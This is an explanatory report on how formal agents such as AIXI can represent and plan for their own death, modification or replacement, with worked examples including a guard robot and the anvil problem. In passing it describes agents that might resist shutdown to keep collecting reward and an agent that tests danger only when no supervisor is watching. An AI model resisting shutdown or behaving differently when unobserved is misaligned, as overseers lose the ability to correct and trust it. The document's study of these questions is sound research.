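# How an embedded agent can plan for events after its own death or modification

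## Agents outside their world and agents inside it

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it acts on. Robots, people and programs running on servers are all examples. Such an agent can be damaged, copied or rewritten, and the world then continues without it or with a changed version of it. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, took most of its definitions from a simpler picture in which the agent stands outside its world and nothing in that world can affect it. Those definitions work well for an agent that lasts as long as its plans, but they need re-examining when a plan extends past the agent's own end.

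Suppose a robot is guarding a person and can save that person's life only by sacrificing itself. Whoever built the robot presumably wants it to do so. Whether it plans to do so depends on how its goal is defined. A goal defined by whether the person is alive can still be evaluated after the robot is destroyed, even though the robot will never see the result, but a goal defined only by the signals reaching the robot cannot. The same problem arises in less dramatic cases, such as when a technician may overwrite the robot's software tonight or the owner may switch to a newer model in the spring, because the robot has to plan now for a time when it will no longer be making decisions in its present form.

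### The loop of actions and percepts

Most formal theories of agents start from a loop. At each time step $t$, the agent sends an action $a_t$ to its environment, and the environment sends back a percept $e_t$, which is everything the agent receives at that step, such as a camera image, with or without a reward signal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the rest of the formalism neatly.

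A history $h$ is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, and a policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the next action for every history. Everitt and colleagues point out that learning does not change a policy defined this way, because the rule already covers every possible history. A robot that avoids wet floors after one bad fall is still following the policy it started with. The agent also has a belief $\rho$, which gives the probability $\rho(e \mid ha)$ of each possible next percept $e$ after history $h$ and action $a$.

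The goal comes in through a utility function $u$, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the history at each step. The agent adds these numbers up over time, but it multiplies each by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that later utility counts for less and the infinite sum stays finite. The value function $V^\pi(h)$ is the total discounted utility that the agent expects from following policy $\pi$ after history $h$:

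$$V^\pi(h) = \sum_{e} \rho(e \mid ha)\,\bigl[\,u(hae) + \gamma\,V^\pi(hae)\,\bigr], \qquad a = \pi(h).$$

The formula starts with the action that the policy prescribes. For each percept that might follow, it adds the utility of the new, longer history to the discounted value of continuing from there, then averages these sums, weighted by the probability of each percept. Because the value function appears on both sides, the formula applies again at every later step, without limit. If every step brings utility 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the equation becomes $V = 1 + 0.9V$, which gives $V = 10$, the highest value any policy could achieve.

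Discounting by itself limits how much the distant future can matter. With the same $\gamma$, two histories that agree for their first fifty steps can differ in total utility by at most about 0.05 out of 10. An agent with this discount has little reason to care about the distant future, whether or not it will still exist then. The interesting cases are therefore those in which the later events happen soon enough, or the discount is mild enough, for those events to affect total utility noticeably.

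The formula also makes two implicit assumptions. The first is that some percept always arrives, since the probabilities $\rho(e \mid ha)$ add up to 1. Death violates this assumption. The same $\pi$ also appears on both sides, so the formula assumes that whoever acts at the next step follows the same rule as now, which is false if the agent is modified.

### AIXI

The formula needs a belief, and AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has the most general one on offer. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, build it up in steps. They begin with an agent that knows its true environment and simply maximises expected reward, where the reward is a number inside the percept. Next comes an agent that does not know its environment and spreads its belief over many candidates. AIXI is the case in which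 the candidates are all computable environments (the technical class is slightly wider, and includes environments that may stop returning percepts) and each environment $\nu$ starts with weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simple worlds count for more. At the outset AIXI chooses

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\nu},$$

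the policy with the highest value averaged over all these worlds, and as percepts come in, the worlds that predicted them badly lose weight. Nobody can build it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper limit of a formal measure of intelligence and adds that neither the agent nor the measure is computable. Its use is as a yardstick: if AIXI goes wrong about its own death, a shortage of data or computing power cannot be the reason.

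### Outside and inside

AIXI is also the standard example of a dualistic agent, one that exists outside its world and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call it a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind from body, because nothing in the environment overwrites its policy. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think that the game is computing him.

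Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, make the same comparison with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. She has no clean input and output channels, and she is smaller than her world, so she cannot store a full model of it. She can also reason about and improve herself. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call Alexei's kind of agent "decoupled". They give their own agents beliefs about a "universe" that includes the agent's policy, so that the agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts.

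The last of Emmy's features matters most for planning beyond an agent's own end. Anything that can happen to a table or a hard disk can happen to her, and three of those things have no equivalent for Alexei.

An embedded agent can come to an end. In the traditional framework, the agent is "immortal", as Orseau and Ring put it in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), and its resources do not depend on those of the environment. Their paper from a year earlier, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, let the environment modify the agent's code. This made mortality an issue, and as a result a reward-maximising agent came to resemble an agent whose only purpose was survival.

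An embedded agent can also change. In the standard agent-environment loop, actions affect only the environment, and the environment affects the agent only through percepts. Everitt and colleagues consider that unrealistic for a physical agent. In their examples, a humanoid robot deliberately plugs itself into a terminal to patch its own code, and a Mars rover accidentally drives into a rock and damages its computer. Both end up with a different policy.

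Something else can also take an embedded agent's place. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that builds a more intelligent successor to pursue its goals. In one sense the first agent holds all the power, because it decides what the successor will be, but in another sense the successor does, because it is much more intelligent.

These possibilities are not always distinct. If a technician wipes the guard robot's memory and installs a new program on the old chassis, one person may say that the robot died and another that it changed. Orseau and Ring leave open what it means for an agent to live and to die, because the answer depends on where the agent ends and its environment begins. In this report, death is the point after which the agent receives no percepts and takes no actions. A modification is a change to the agent's policy, utility function, beliefs or memory, whether the agent or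 the world makes it. The successor is the agent that acts after a modification or replacement.

The loop can still describe Emmy, within limits. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) worked out a condition for this in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Their agent is a machine inside a computational world such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells turn black or white according to their eight neighbours. The same rule governs the agent and the rest of the grid. They proved that the agent's interaction with its surroundings still has the form of the ordinary loop, provided that its input region includes everything outside the agent that can affect its internal state over some number of steps.

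That condition is hard to meet. Suppose a stray pattern crosses the grid and crashes into the agent's memory. Either it arrives from outside the input region, and the theorem does not apply, or it counts as another input, and the rule for updating the agent's internal state must also cover the agent's wreckage. So the loop describes an embedded agent fairly well only while the agent stays intact, and the guard robot's problem extends past that point.

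### What a goal can be about

The robot needs a model that includes the person if it is to have a goal about the person and not just about the camera. An ontology is the set of things and states that exist according to a model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a simple formal version of such a model, with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the model takes in the agent's action, moves to a new hidden state and emits a sensor symbol, which is all the agent sees.

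For example, a robot's camera image is a grid of coloured dots, while its ontology might contain a room with a door, a cupboard and a person, who is somewhere in particular and is either alive or dead. Many possible states of the room produce the same image, since the person may be standing behind the cupboard or may have left. If somebody smashes the camera, it stops producing images, but the possible states of the room still differ from one another.

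Some world models do not contain an ontology of this sort. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish models that predict observations from actions, models that predict the agent's actions from its observations, and models that predict both together. They credit the third kind to the idea of embedded agency. In all three, a "state" is a class of histories that lead to the same predictions about future observations, future actions or both, so the models leave out differences that will never show up in an observation or an action. If a robot is about to lose its camera for good, whether a person is alive or dead may be such a difference, and even a model that includes the robot may then fail to represent it.

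The post *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* classifies goals by what the utility function takes as input. It assumes a boundary between agent and environment, with environmental states on one side, the agent's internal states on the other, and observations and actions crossing between them. A utility function can depend on any of these four or on a mixture. A machine that maximises the number of paperclips in the universe has an environment-based goal, even if it can observe the universe only through a computer monitor. A machine designed to build itself a perfect virtual reality has an observation-based goal. The utility function of the post's "twitch-bot" depends only on the act of twitching, and that of its "happiness bot" depends only on an internal state.

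For an embedded agent, observations, actions, environmental states and internal states reduce to three domains: percepts, histories and states of the world. Observations are percepts, and actions and percepts together make up histories. States of the world include both environmental states and the agent's internal states, because its memory and circuits are part of the world.

| The goal is a function of | Name | The guard robot's goal in this form |
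|---|---|---|
| percepts, $r(e_t)$ | perception-based reward | the camera shows an unharmed person |
| actions and percepts, $u(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)$ | history-based utility | the robot has stepped in, and the camera shows an unharmed person |
| world states, $U(s_t)$ | state-based utility | the person is alive |

De Blanc notes that a goal defined over percepts keeps its meaning however much the agent revises its theory of physics, because the set of possible percept sequences stays the same. AIXI's goal is of this type. De Blanc still finds such a goal unsatisfactory, because the people who build an agent care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those.

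Utility functions over histories are more general than reward, which is the special case in which a history's utility equals the last reward received. Everitt and colleagues see the main advantage as letting the goal depend on the agent's own actions, which can prevent the agent from, for example, manipulating its reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to utilities over whole histories. Some of the agent's hypotheses predict a history only up to a certain point. If that means the history ends there, someone has to decide what an unfinished history is worth, a problem that bears directly on death.

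An agent with state-based utility does not have to receive anything for a future state to count in its plans. It works out how likely each future state of the world is under each policy and weighs the states by $U$, including states in which it no longer exists. This method depends on an ontology that may turn out to be wrong. Defining utility over states is also not enough to make an agent plan for events after its death. The happiness bot's goal is state-based too, once its circuits count as part of the world, but that goal does not depend on anything that happens after those circuits are gone.

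The three kinds of goal can often lead to the same actions while the agent survives unmodified, but they lead to different actions when death or modification is involved. Two tests apply to each kind. The first is whether it still ranks the agent's options correctly when one of them ends in the agent's death. The second is whether it does so when a different policy or utility function will be in control afterwards.

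## What death is for a formal agent, and whether the agent can learn of it

The value function takes for granted that another percept will arrive. To drop that assumption, a theorist can let the probabilities of the possible percepts add up to less than 1. A belief with this property is a semimeasure, and the amount missing after history $h$ and action $a$ is its semimeasure loss:

$$L(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e} \rho(e \mid ha).$$

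If a robot's model gives probability 0.6 to a bright camera image and 0.3 to a dark one, the remaining 0.1 is the loss. Martin and colleagues interpret this loss as the probability that the agent dies at this step. Without a new percept, the policy has no new history to act on, so the loop stops. The definition covers any assignment of death risks to histories, because there is always a semimeasure with exactly those losses.

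The theory of AIXI uses semimeasures because some of the programs that AIXI considers print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify and remove all of these programs, so AIXI's belief has to include them, along with their missing probability. Semimeasures were not introduced to model death, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, mention two possible readings of the missing probability, that the environment ends or that the agent dies, and remark that "nothing hinges on the interpretation". That is true of their theorems, but the difference matters for the guard robot, because if the robot dies and the environment continues, there may still be a person to protect.

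### Death as a state that never changes

A more familiar way to model death is as an absorbing state, which the agent can enter but never leave. In the version that Martin and colleagues define, the environment returns the same "death percept", made up of an observation and a reward $r^d$, at every later step, whatever the agent does. The agent has no use for the observation, since no later action has any effect, but it counts the reward at every step from then on, so the value of $r^d$ makes a large difference.

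*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) uses an absorbing state to represent an agent whose sensors, policy and actuators have all stopped working. The paper describes this state as terminal only relative to the agent, because a mechanic may later repair the parts, but the agent can no longer do anything to bring that about.

Taken literally, the two definitions conflict, since percepts stop in one and continue forever in the other. Martin and colleagues prove that they nevertheless lead to the same behaviour if $r^d = 0$ and the agent maximises expected total reward. They start from any environment in which percepts may stop, and build a second environment in which they never do:

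1. Every ordinary percept keeps its old probability.
2. The missing probability goes to the death percept, so the total is now 1.
3. Once the death percept has appeared, it has probability 1 at every later step.

The value of a policy is a sum over possible futures. Futures in which the agent is alive contribute the same rewards, with the same probabilities, in both environments. Futures in which it has died contribute nothing in either, because the original environment produces no percepts, and therefore no rewards, after death, and every reward after death in the new one is 0. Each policy therefore has the same value in both environments, so the best policy is also the same.

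Suppose an agent receives reward 1 at each step it survives, survives each step with probability 0.9, and discounts by $\gamma = 0.9$. Its value satisfies $V = 0.9(1 + 0.9V)$, which gives about 4.7. A death state with reward 0 adds $0.1 \times 0$ to the right-hand side, so $V$ stays the same. If the death state's reward $r^d$ were 1 instead, being dead would be worth 10, and $V$ would rise to 10, the value for an immortal agent, so the agent would be indifferent to the risk of dying.

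So an agent whose probabilities sum to less than 1 has an implicit death reward of 0.

### Why the zero matters

An action that leads to certain death has value 0. If all rewards are zero or positive, the agent will not take that action when another available action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, any action that leaves a chance of survival has negative value, so the agent kills itself at the first opportunity. Martin and colleagues prove both results for an agent that knows its true environment and for death that is certain and immediate. If the risk of death is only partial, the agent weighs it against the rewards it might gain.

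This is odd, because the zero point of a reward scale is normally arbitrary. In an environment where percepts never stop, adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. When percepts can stop, the agent collects the extra $c$ only while it lives, so a policy with a longer expected life gains more from a positive $c$ and loses more from a negative one.

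For example, suppose that an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ can either live on with a reward of 0.2 per step or die at once. Living is worth 2 and dying 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, living is worth −8 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent now prefers to die, although nothing about the world has changed. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change the agent's preference, because zero stays zero. An explicit death state removes the problem if its reward shifts along with the others. Death is then worth −10, so the agent again prefers to live. But someone has to choose $r^d$, and a single number for every death does not reflect what the death achieved.

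Martin and colleagues suggest a use for this dependence on the reward range. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was capable enough to find a way, so nobody would have to specify or enforce a condition for shutting it down. They present the idea tentatively. A suicidal agent would be dangerous, and designing a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard.

Wyeth and Hutter's work on utilities over whole histories includes a "perilous" environment, in which the agent chooses between action 1, which always brings reward 1, and action 2, which ends the interaction with probability ½ and otherwise brings reward 2. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$.

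| Step | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × ½ = ½ | 2 × ½ × ½ = ½ |
| 2 | 1 × ¼ = ¼ | 2 × ¼ × ¼ = ⅛ |
| 3 | 1 × ⅛ = ⅛ | 2 × ⅛ × ⅛ = 1/32 |
| All steps | 1 | ⅔ |

The last factor in the right-hand column is the chance of still being alive. At the first step the two policies do equally well, because the double reward makes up for the risk. The risky policy is worth less only because the agent may miss later rewards. If the designer subtracts 3 from all the rewards, the safe policy is worth −2 and the risky one −⅓, so the agent should take the risk.

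### What an unfinished history is worth

Death is worth 0 in these examples because the agent adds up its rewards until they stop. Wyeth and Hutter allow other ways to value death. They prove that a semimeasure determines exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories. The probability missing from the semimeasure at each point becomes the probability that the history ends there. Expected utility is then an ordinary average, as long as the utility function also assigns values to histories that end.

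The guard robot's utility function could, for instance, give a high value to a history that ends just after the robot has stepped between the person and the danger. The robot would then no longer prefer every life with positive reward to death. But the utility can depend only on what the robot did and perceived before the history ended.

Wyeth and Hutter limit this freedom by requiring the utility function to be continuous, to guarantee that a best policy exists. Roughly, this means that histories that agree for a very long time must have almost the same utility. In their example of what can go wrong without continuity, an agent receives a single reward of $1 - 1/t$ if it first acts at step $t$. Waiting one more step is always better, so there is no best time to act. Continuity also rules out a penalty for death that stays equally large however late the death comes, but allows one that shrinks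 with the discount.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter are not convinced that semimeasure loss represents death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to coincide with a real chance of dying. A program that stops printing may just have failed as a predictor. The missing probability would then measure the agent's uncertainty about its next percept, and some percept would still arrive.

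Suppose a belief gives probability 0.5 to a percept with reward 2 and 0.3 to a percept with reward 1, with 0.2 missing. If those are the only two percepts, the true probability of the one with reward 2 could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. The set of all ordinary probability distributions that assign the missing 0.2 is a credal set. Each member gives every event at least as much probability as the belief does.

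The agent still needs a rule for making decisions with a whole set of distributions. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a way of averaging with probabilities that do not add up. For a utility function $u$ that is never negative, it is

$$\oint u\,d\rho = \int_0^\infty \rho(u \ge b)\,db = \min_{p} \mathbb{E}_p[u],$$

where $p$ ranges over the credal set. The middle expression goes through every threshold $b$ and adds up the probability that the belief definitely assigns to getting at least $b$. In the example, the agent is certain to get at least 1 and has a definite probability of 0.5 of getting 2, so the integral is $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$. The right-hand expression gives the same answer as a worst case, with all the missing probability going to the lower reward. The death interpretation gives only $0.5 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 1 = 1.3$, because nothing arrives in the remaining cases.

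If the lower reward had been 0, both methods would have given 1. More generally, Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of total discounted reward equals the standard value function when the possible rewards are nonnegative and include 0. In that case, the worst that can follow a gap in the predictions is reward 0 forever, which is worth the same as death.

The match fails in the perilous environment, where the lowest reward is 1, and the failure is large enough to reverse the recommendation. Under the worst-case rule, an agent that always takes action 2 can count on at least 1 per step, which is worth 1 in total. It also gets an extra 1 at each step it survives, which adds ⅓. This risky policy is therefore worth 4/3, while the safe one is still worth 1. If the ½ is a real chance of destruction, the rule gives bad advice, because the agent is counting on rewards it will not be there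 to receive.

The worst-case rule has some advantages. Every distribution in the credal set adds up to 1, so adding a constant to all rewards changes every policy's value by the same amount, and the dependence on the reward range disappears. Under suitable conditions, a computation can also approximate the resulting value from below, which is not true in general of the standard value function when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. They also find that not every utility function over ended histories fits the worst-case form. The guard robot's might not, since it could rank a heroic death above some possible continuations of the same history.

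In AIXI's case, each interpretation probably fits only part of the missing probability. Some of it may come from programs that model a real end to the percepts and some from programs that stop making predictions, but the mathematics does not distinguish between the two.

### What survival teaches

An agent that does not know its environment also has to estimate its risk of dying, from evidence that never includes its own death. Suppose it starts with equal odds on a safe world and on a world in which it dies with probability 10% at each step, and the two worlds look the same while it is alive. The next percept is certain to arrive in the safe world and has a probability of 0.9 of arriving in the risky one, so each survived step multiplies the odds on the risky world by 0.9. After 20 steps those odds are $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ to 1, and the probability of the risky world has fallen from 50%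 to about 11%. The agent now puts its chance of dying at the next step at about 1%, although the chance is still 10% if it is in the risky world.

Martin and colleagues prove this in general. Every risky world has a safe twin, made by scaling up the percept probabilities to sum to 1. In the camera example, 0.6 and 0.3 become ⅔ and ⅓. Each time the agent survives a risky step, its belief shifts from the risky world towards the twin, and it never shifts back. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky world, and the agent cannot learn from that. They call this an observation selection effect. They also prove that AIXI's estimate of its probability of death goes to 0 over time along the actions it actually takes, even if the true world is risky.

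In a world with a constant 10% risk of death at each step, the chance of surviving forever is zero, so no agent there has a chance of reaching that limit. The limit matters more in worlds where the risk is occasional or fades with time. The shift over a finite number of steps happens in both kinds of world.

This inference is sound if the starting odds were reasonable. If 1,000 agents start in each world, then after 20 steps all 1,000 in the safe world are alive, along with about 122 in the risky one. About 11% of the survivors are therefore in the risky world, which is the probability each of them assigns to being there. Agents are also rarely badly misled, because an agent in the risky world must survive a run of dangers that only one in 1,000 survives before its odds of being safe rise 1,000-fold.

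After one step, a surviving agent's probability for the risky world is about 47%, while an observer who saw the agent die would put it at 100%. Death had a probability of 5% at the start, so the average of the two figures, weighted by their probabilities, is the original 50%. The possibility of death offsets the survivor's added confidence that it is not in the risky world, but the agent only ever observes its own survival. An engineer who watched all 2,000 agents would see the 878 deaths and could work out the risk quite accurately.

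The main weakness is that the agent depends so heavily on its starting odds of survival. If they were too optimistic, the agent will never correct them by surviving, and it will go on taking bad risks for as long as it lives.

### Actions the agent has never tried

An agent can believe that it will survive without believing that it is immortal. Martin and colleagues describe a world with only two actions, one that is always safe and one that amounts to jumping off a cliff. With ordinary positive rewards, an agent that takes the cliff seriously never jumps, so its survival is no evidence about what a jump would do. Its estimate of the risk on its actual path may be zero, but its belief about jumping doesn't change. It could come to think that the jump was safe only by jumping and surviving.

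This is useful if the cliff is real, but an agent can be just as stubborn about an imaginary danger. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting weights that can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy. Most of the weight goes to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. They call that outcome "hell", and an agent that maximises total reward values it the same as death.

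*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows why experience does not help. While the agent follows the policy, the threatening world makes the same predictions as AIXI's ordinary mixture, so it never loses weight relative to that mixture. If the best possible value is 1, the weights can be set so that the agent deviates only when it expects obeying to yield less than some small $\varepsilon$, such as 0.01. In one example, the agent gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. AIXI sticks to a dogmatic policy that gets a third of the bits right, although random guessing would get half right.

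An agent's beliefs about fatal actions come largely from its starting weights and whatever indirect evidence it can find. A well-known thought experiment concerns whether that is enough to keep a physical agent alive.

### The anvil problem

The anvil problem is whether AIXI, if it could be run on a real computer and given a robot arm and an anvil, would learn not to smash the computer. *Anvil Problem*, a page on the Alignment Forum, credits it to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He claimed that AIXI would at some point "drop an anvil on [its own head] just to see what happens", and that so would AIXItl, a computable version that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. They would do this, he said, because neither can conceive of an outside event changing its own computation.

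As *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* points out, AIXI's hypotheses include programs that produce finitely many percepts and then hang, so AIXI can represent its own death. But to predict its death, AIXI must also assign such a program a high probability at the right moment.

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues through a dialogue between a critic of AIXI and a defender named Xia that AIXI would not learn to expect its own death. Xia proposes adding a DEATH symbol to the 0s and 1s that AIXI receives and deleting every hypothesis in which anything else follows it. This is close to the death percept that Martin and colleagues later defined. The critic replies that an agent that has seen only 0s and 1s will never strongly expect the new symbol, because a program that reproduces the record and then switches to DEATH is longer than one that reproduces the record and carries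 on. If the switch takes eight extra bits, the first program has 1/256 the weight of the second.

Readers of the dialogue disagreed about which program is longer. One commenter, Cyan, argued that a program that models the physical world, including AIXI's computer, would need an extra rule to keep the percepts coming after the computer was destroyed. Another, itaibn0, answered that every program in AIXI's class already treats the computer as special, because it has to pick out where in the world the percepts appear. Both points seem right, but they don't settle the dispute. A program might find the percepts by reading the voltage on a certain wire. Once the wire is gone, the program might hang, or it might print whatever it finds in the same spot, and it is not obvious which rule is shorter.

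However, AIXI may not need to expect its percepts to stop, because the equivalence theorem makes it enough to expect a black image and reward 0 forever. Bensinger's critic doubts that AIXI would expect even this, since every dark spell and every punishment in AIXI's experience has ended.

The more AIXI expects to gain from dropping the anvil, the more doubt is needed to stop it. Suppose its present policy is worth 5 out of 10, and it expects 5.5 from dropping the anvil unless the drop leads to permanent zero reward. It will refrain if it gives that outcome a probability above 1 in 11. To drop the anvil, it would also need a reason to expect the 5.5. Yudkowsky's claim that AIXI *will* drop the anvil is therefore stronger than the argument supports. The argument does show that nothing in AIXI's definition guarantees the belief that would stop it.

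The most direct reply is to give the agent that belief, through its starting weights or through training. Xia suggests that a supervisor could punish AIXI a little more each time it gets closer to something dangerous. The critic objects that AIXI would learn what its supervisors consider dangerous, which may not include unfamiliar threats, and that a small punishment would not outweigh a large reward AIXI imagined at the bottom of a cliff. The critic also argues that AIXI would notice that punishments come from a person with a hand near a button, and might test the cliff when nobody was there.

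These problems are serious, but some of them apply to any learner. Cyan remarked that his own children would have maimed or killed themselves without their parents' precautions. *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* similarly argues that humans survived for a very long time while believing that the mind was separate from the body, and suggests that evolution used pain to patch the problem. Bensinger replies that a child is merely ignorant and can grow out of it, whereas AIXI starts with a bias that more data may not remove. The main disagreement is over whether enough evidence could give AIXI an accurate conception of death. Bensinger concedes that if it could, his criticism is "very wrong".

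An agent could get some of that evidence by watching others. People have never experienced their own deaths, but they have seen other people die and assume that they are made similarly. A commenter called matheist proposed putting several AIXItl agents in a room with mirrors and letting each read the others' percepts and rewards. If an anvil falls on one agent, the rest will see its percepts turn to garbage and might conclude that they should avoid anvils. Another commenter, cromulented, objected that agent B's destruction would be just another percept for agent A, whose own percepts would continue. A further obstacle, which Bensinger also raises, is that an AIXItl is too large to be one of its own hypotheses, so A can never fully model B, or itself, as an AIXItl.

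This objection shows that A could not understand B perfectly, but A does not need to. A only has to find a short program in which a machine's percepts depend on the state of its hardware and A's own percepts come from such a machine. Whether such a program would gain enough weight is again an open question.

Itaibn0 proposed a variant that avoids the inference from one agent to another. A single AIXI runs on several machines in different places, which share their data. When a machine is destroyed, the agent loses its camera and arm there, and it can learn that this makes rewards harder to get. It would then directly experience losing parts of itself before it had to consider losing the whole. According to a comment by Wyeth on Bensinger's dialogue, Hutter expects that the anvil problem will not matter in practice, because an agent that watches its own actions through a camera will form a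 model of its hardware. Variants of AIXI that predict their own actions as well as their percepts extend this idea.

Even if one of these replies works, AIXI will have learned only to avoid the end of its rewards. Bensinger notes in the comments that a program that halts is closer to a prediction that everything, including AIXI, comes to an end than to a prediction of what the world would look like without AIXI. A guard robot with such a model could learn to avoid the anvil but still be unable to represent the person who is alive after the anvil falls.

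## Why a reward read from perceptions cannot rank what happens after death

A better model would not help the guard robot, because the problem lies in its goal. Even if the robot could accurately predict what will happen to the person, the attackers and the room once it is gone, those predictions would not change its plans as long as its goal is a perception-based reward.

The argument for this has three premises:

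1. The agent's total reward depends only on its percepts.
2. The agent receives no percepts after its death.
3. Two futures can give the agent the same percepts until its death and still differ afterwards.

If the agent dies after step $T$ in two such futures and receives the same percepts $e_1, \ldots, e_T$ in both, its total reward is $r(e_1) + \ldots + r(e_T)$ in both. The agent has no reason to prefer either future, even if the person lives for decades in one and dies within the minute in the other. When outcomes are uncertain, two policies have the same expected reward if they give the same probability to every possible sequence of percepts before death, however differently they affect the world after the agent dies.

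Premise 1 reflects how goals are usually defined in reinforcement learning. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a numerical signal that the agent receives, though self-sacrifice looks like a hard case. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold.

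### The guard robot over ten years

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version of the guard robot's problem in which assassins shoot at the person and the robot can stop the bullets only with its own body.

Suppose the robot has three options. It can shield the person, which destroys the robot at once and gives the person a 90% chance of surviving. It can destroy itself in a corner for no purpose, which leaves the person with a 20% chance. Or it can stay back, which also leaves the person with a 20% chance but keeps the robot intact. If the person survives the attack, they will live at least ten more years, and the robot's goal covers those ten years without discounting.

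| Scoring rule | Shield | Self-destruct | Stay back |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 per year of seeing the person alive | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 per year of seeing the person dead | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| +1 per year of seeing the person alive, and $d$ per year of being dead | $10d$ | $10d$ | 2 |
| +1 per year that the person is alive, seen or not | 9 | 2 | 2 |

If the robot scores a point for each year in which it sees the person alive, it stays back. Shielding would give the person seven more expected years, but the robot would not be there to see any of them.

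If the robot loses a point for each year in which it sees the person dead, it prefers its own destruction to an expected score of −8. But it still has no preference between shielding the person and destroying itself in the corner. If crossing the room to the person reduces its reward by even 0.01, it will choose the corner.

A designer could try to correct this with a reward $d$ for each year the robot is dead. The robot then prefers dying to staying back when $d$ is above 0.2, and prefers staying back when $d$ is below 0.2. But shielding and self-destruction both score $10d$, so no value of $d$ can make the robot prefer shielding to destroying itself for no purpose.

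Only the last rule, a state-based utility, ranks shielding first. It scores self-destruction and staying back equally because the robot's survival doesn't count toward the score. To discourage waste, a designer could subtract 1 for the loss of the robot, which changes the scores to 8 for shielding, 1 for self-destruction and 2 for staying back.

The perception-based rules can fail even when death is not certain. Suppose the robot has a probability $p$ of surviving the bullets, regardless of whether the person survives. If it gets +1 per year of seeing the person alive and no death reward, shielding has an expected reward of $9p$, because the robot has to be alive to see anything. This is better than staying back only if $p$ is above about 22%. A robot with a 20% chance of surviving would stay back, even though shielding is just as good for the person as before.

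One of the proofs in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) still uses a constant death reward, setting all reward after shutdown to 0. An agent that expects positive rewards therefore has the same reason to resist a shutdown that would prevent a fire as one that would cause a fire.

### Letting the dead agent go on observing

One way to avoid the conclusion is to reject premise 2 and let percepts continue after death. Kosoy considers two versions of this idea. Her framework assumes an endless sequence of actions and observations, but it does not require the agent to perceive its reward. In one of her examples, Alice lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa, though she may never see the result.

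Rewards in this framework depend on what Kosoy calls an "instrumental state", which amounts to the probabilities of all future observations under every possible policy. Two situations are different instrumental states only if some policy could reveal a difference between them, at least statistically. For example, the guard robot's reward could depend on whether a person behind a closed door is alive, because the robot could find out by opening the door.

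The simplest way to add death is a special observation that the agent never receives while alive and always receives afterwards, much like the death percept that Martin and colleagues define. But a dead robot can no longer open a door, and it will get the same observation forever whether or not the person escaped. Both outcomes are therefore the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. Kosoy concludes that this seems incompatible with self-sacrifice that depends on what the world will be like after the agent's death. In the table, the special observation brings back the constant $d$.

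In her other version, the dead agent becomes a "ghost" that still observes the real world but can no longer affect it. An agent that favours simple hypotheses might come to expect this without its designer's help. If a camera monitors a room, a simple program may describe the room and the camera's view, and keep producing a virtual video of the room after the agent has shut down. The ghost would see different things depending on whether the person survived, so the robot could have a reason to shield the person.

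Kosoy calls the ghost "a very fragile construct" and thinks it unlikely to guarantee reasonable behaviour. The guard robot shows one way it could fail. Suppose the robot expects to keep seeing the room where it died. Suppose also that if shielding works, the person flees and is gone for good after a year. The ghost sees a living person for only that year, so shielding is worth 0.9. Staying back is still worth 2, because the robot can follow a surviving person around for ten years, so it stays back.

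If the imagined video followed the person instead, shielding would be worth 9 and the robot would correctly choose it. But no video will arrive in either case, so the robot can never find out that it expected the wrong one. Whether it saves the person would therefore depend on which of the two false hypotheses has the shorter program.

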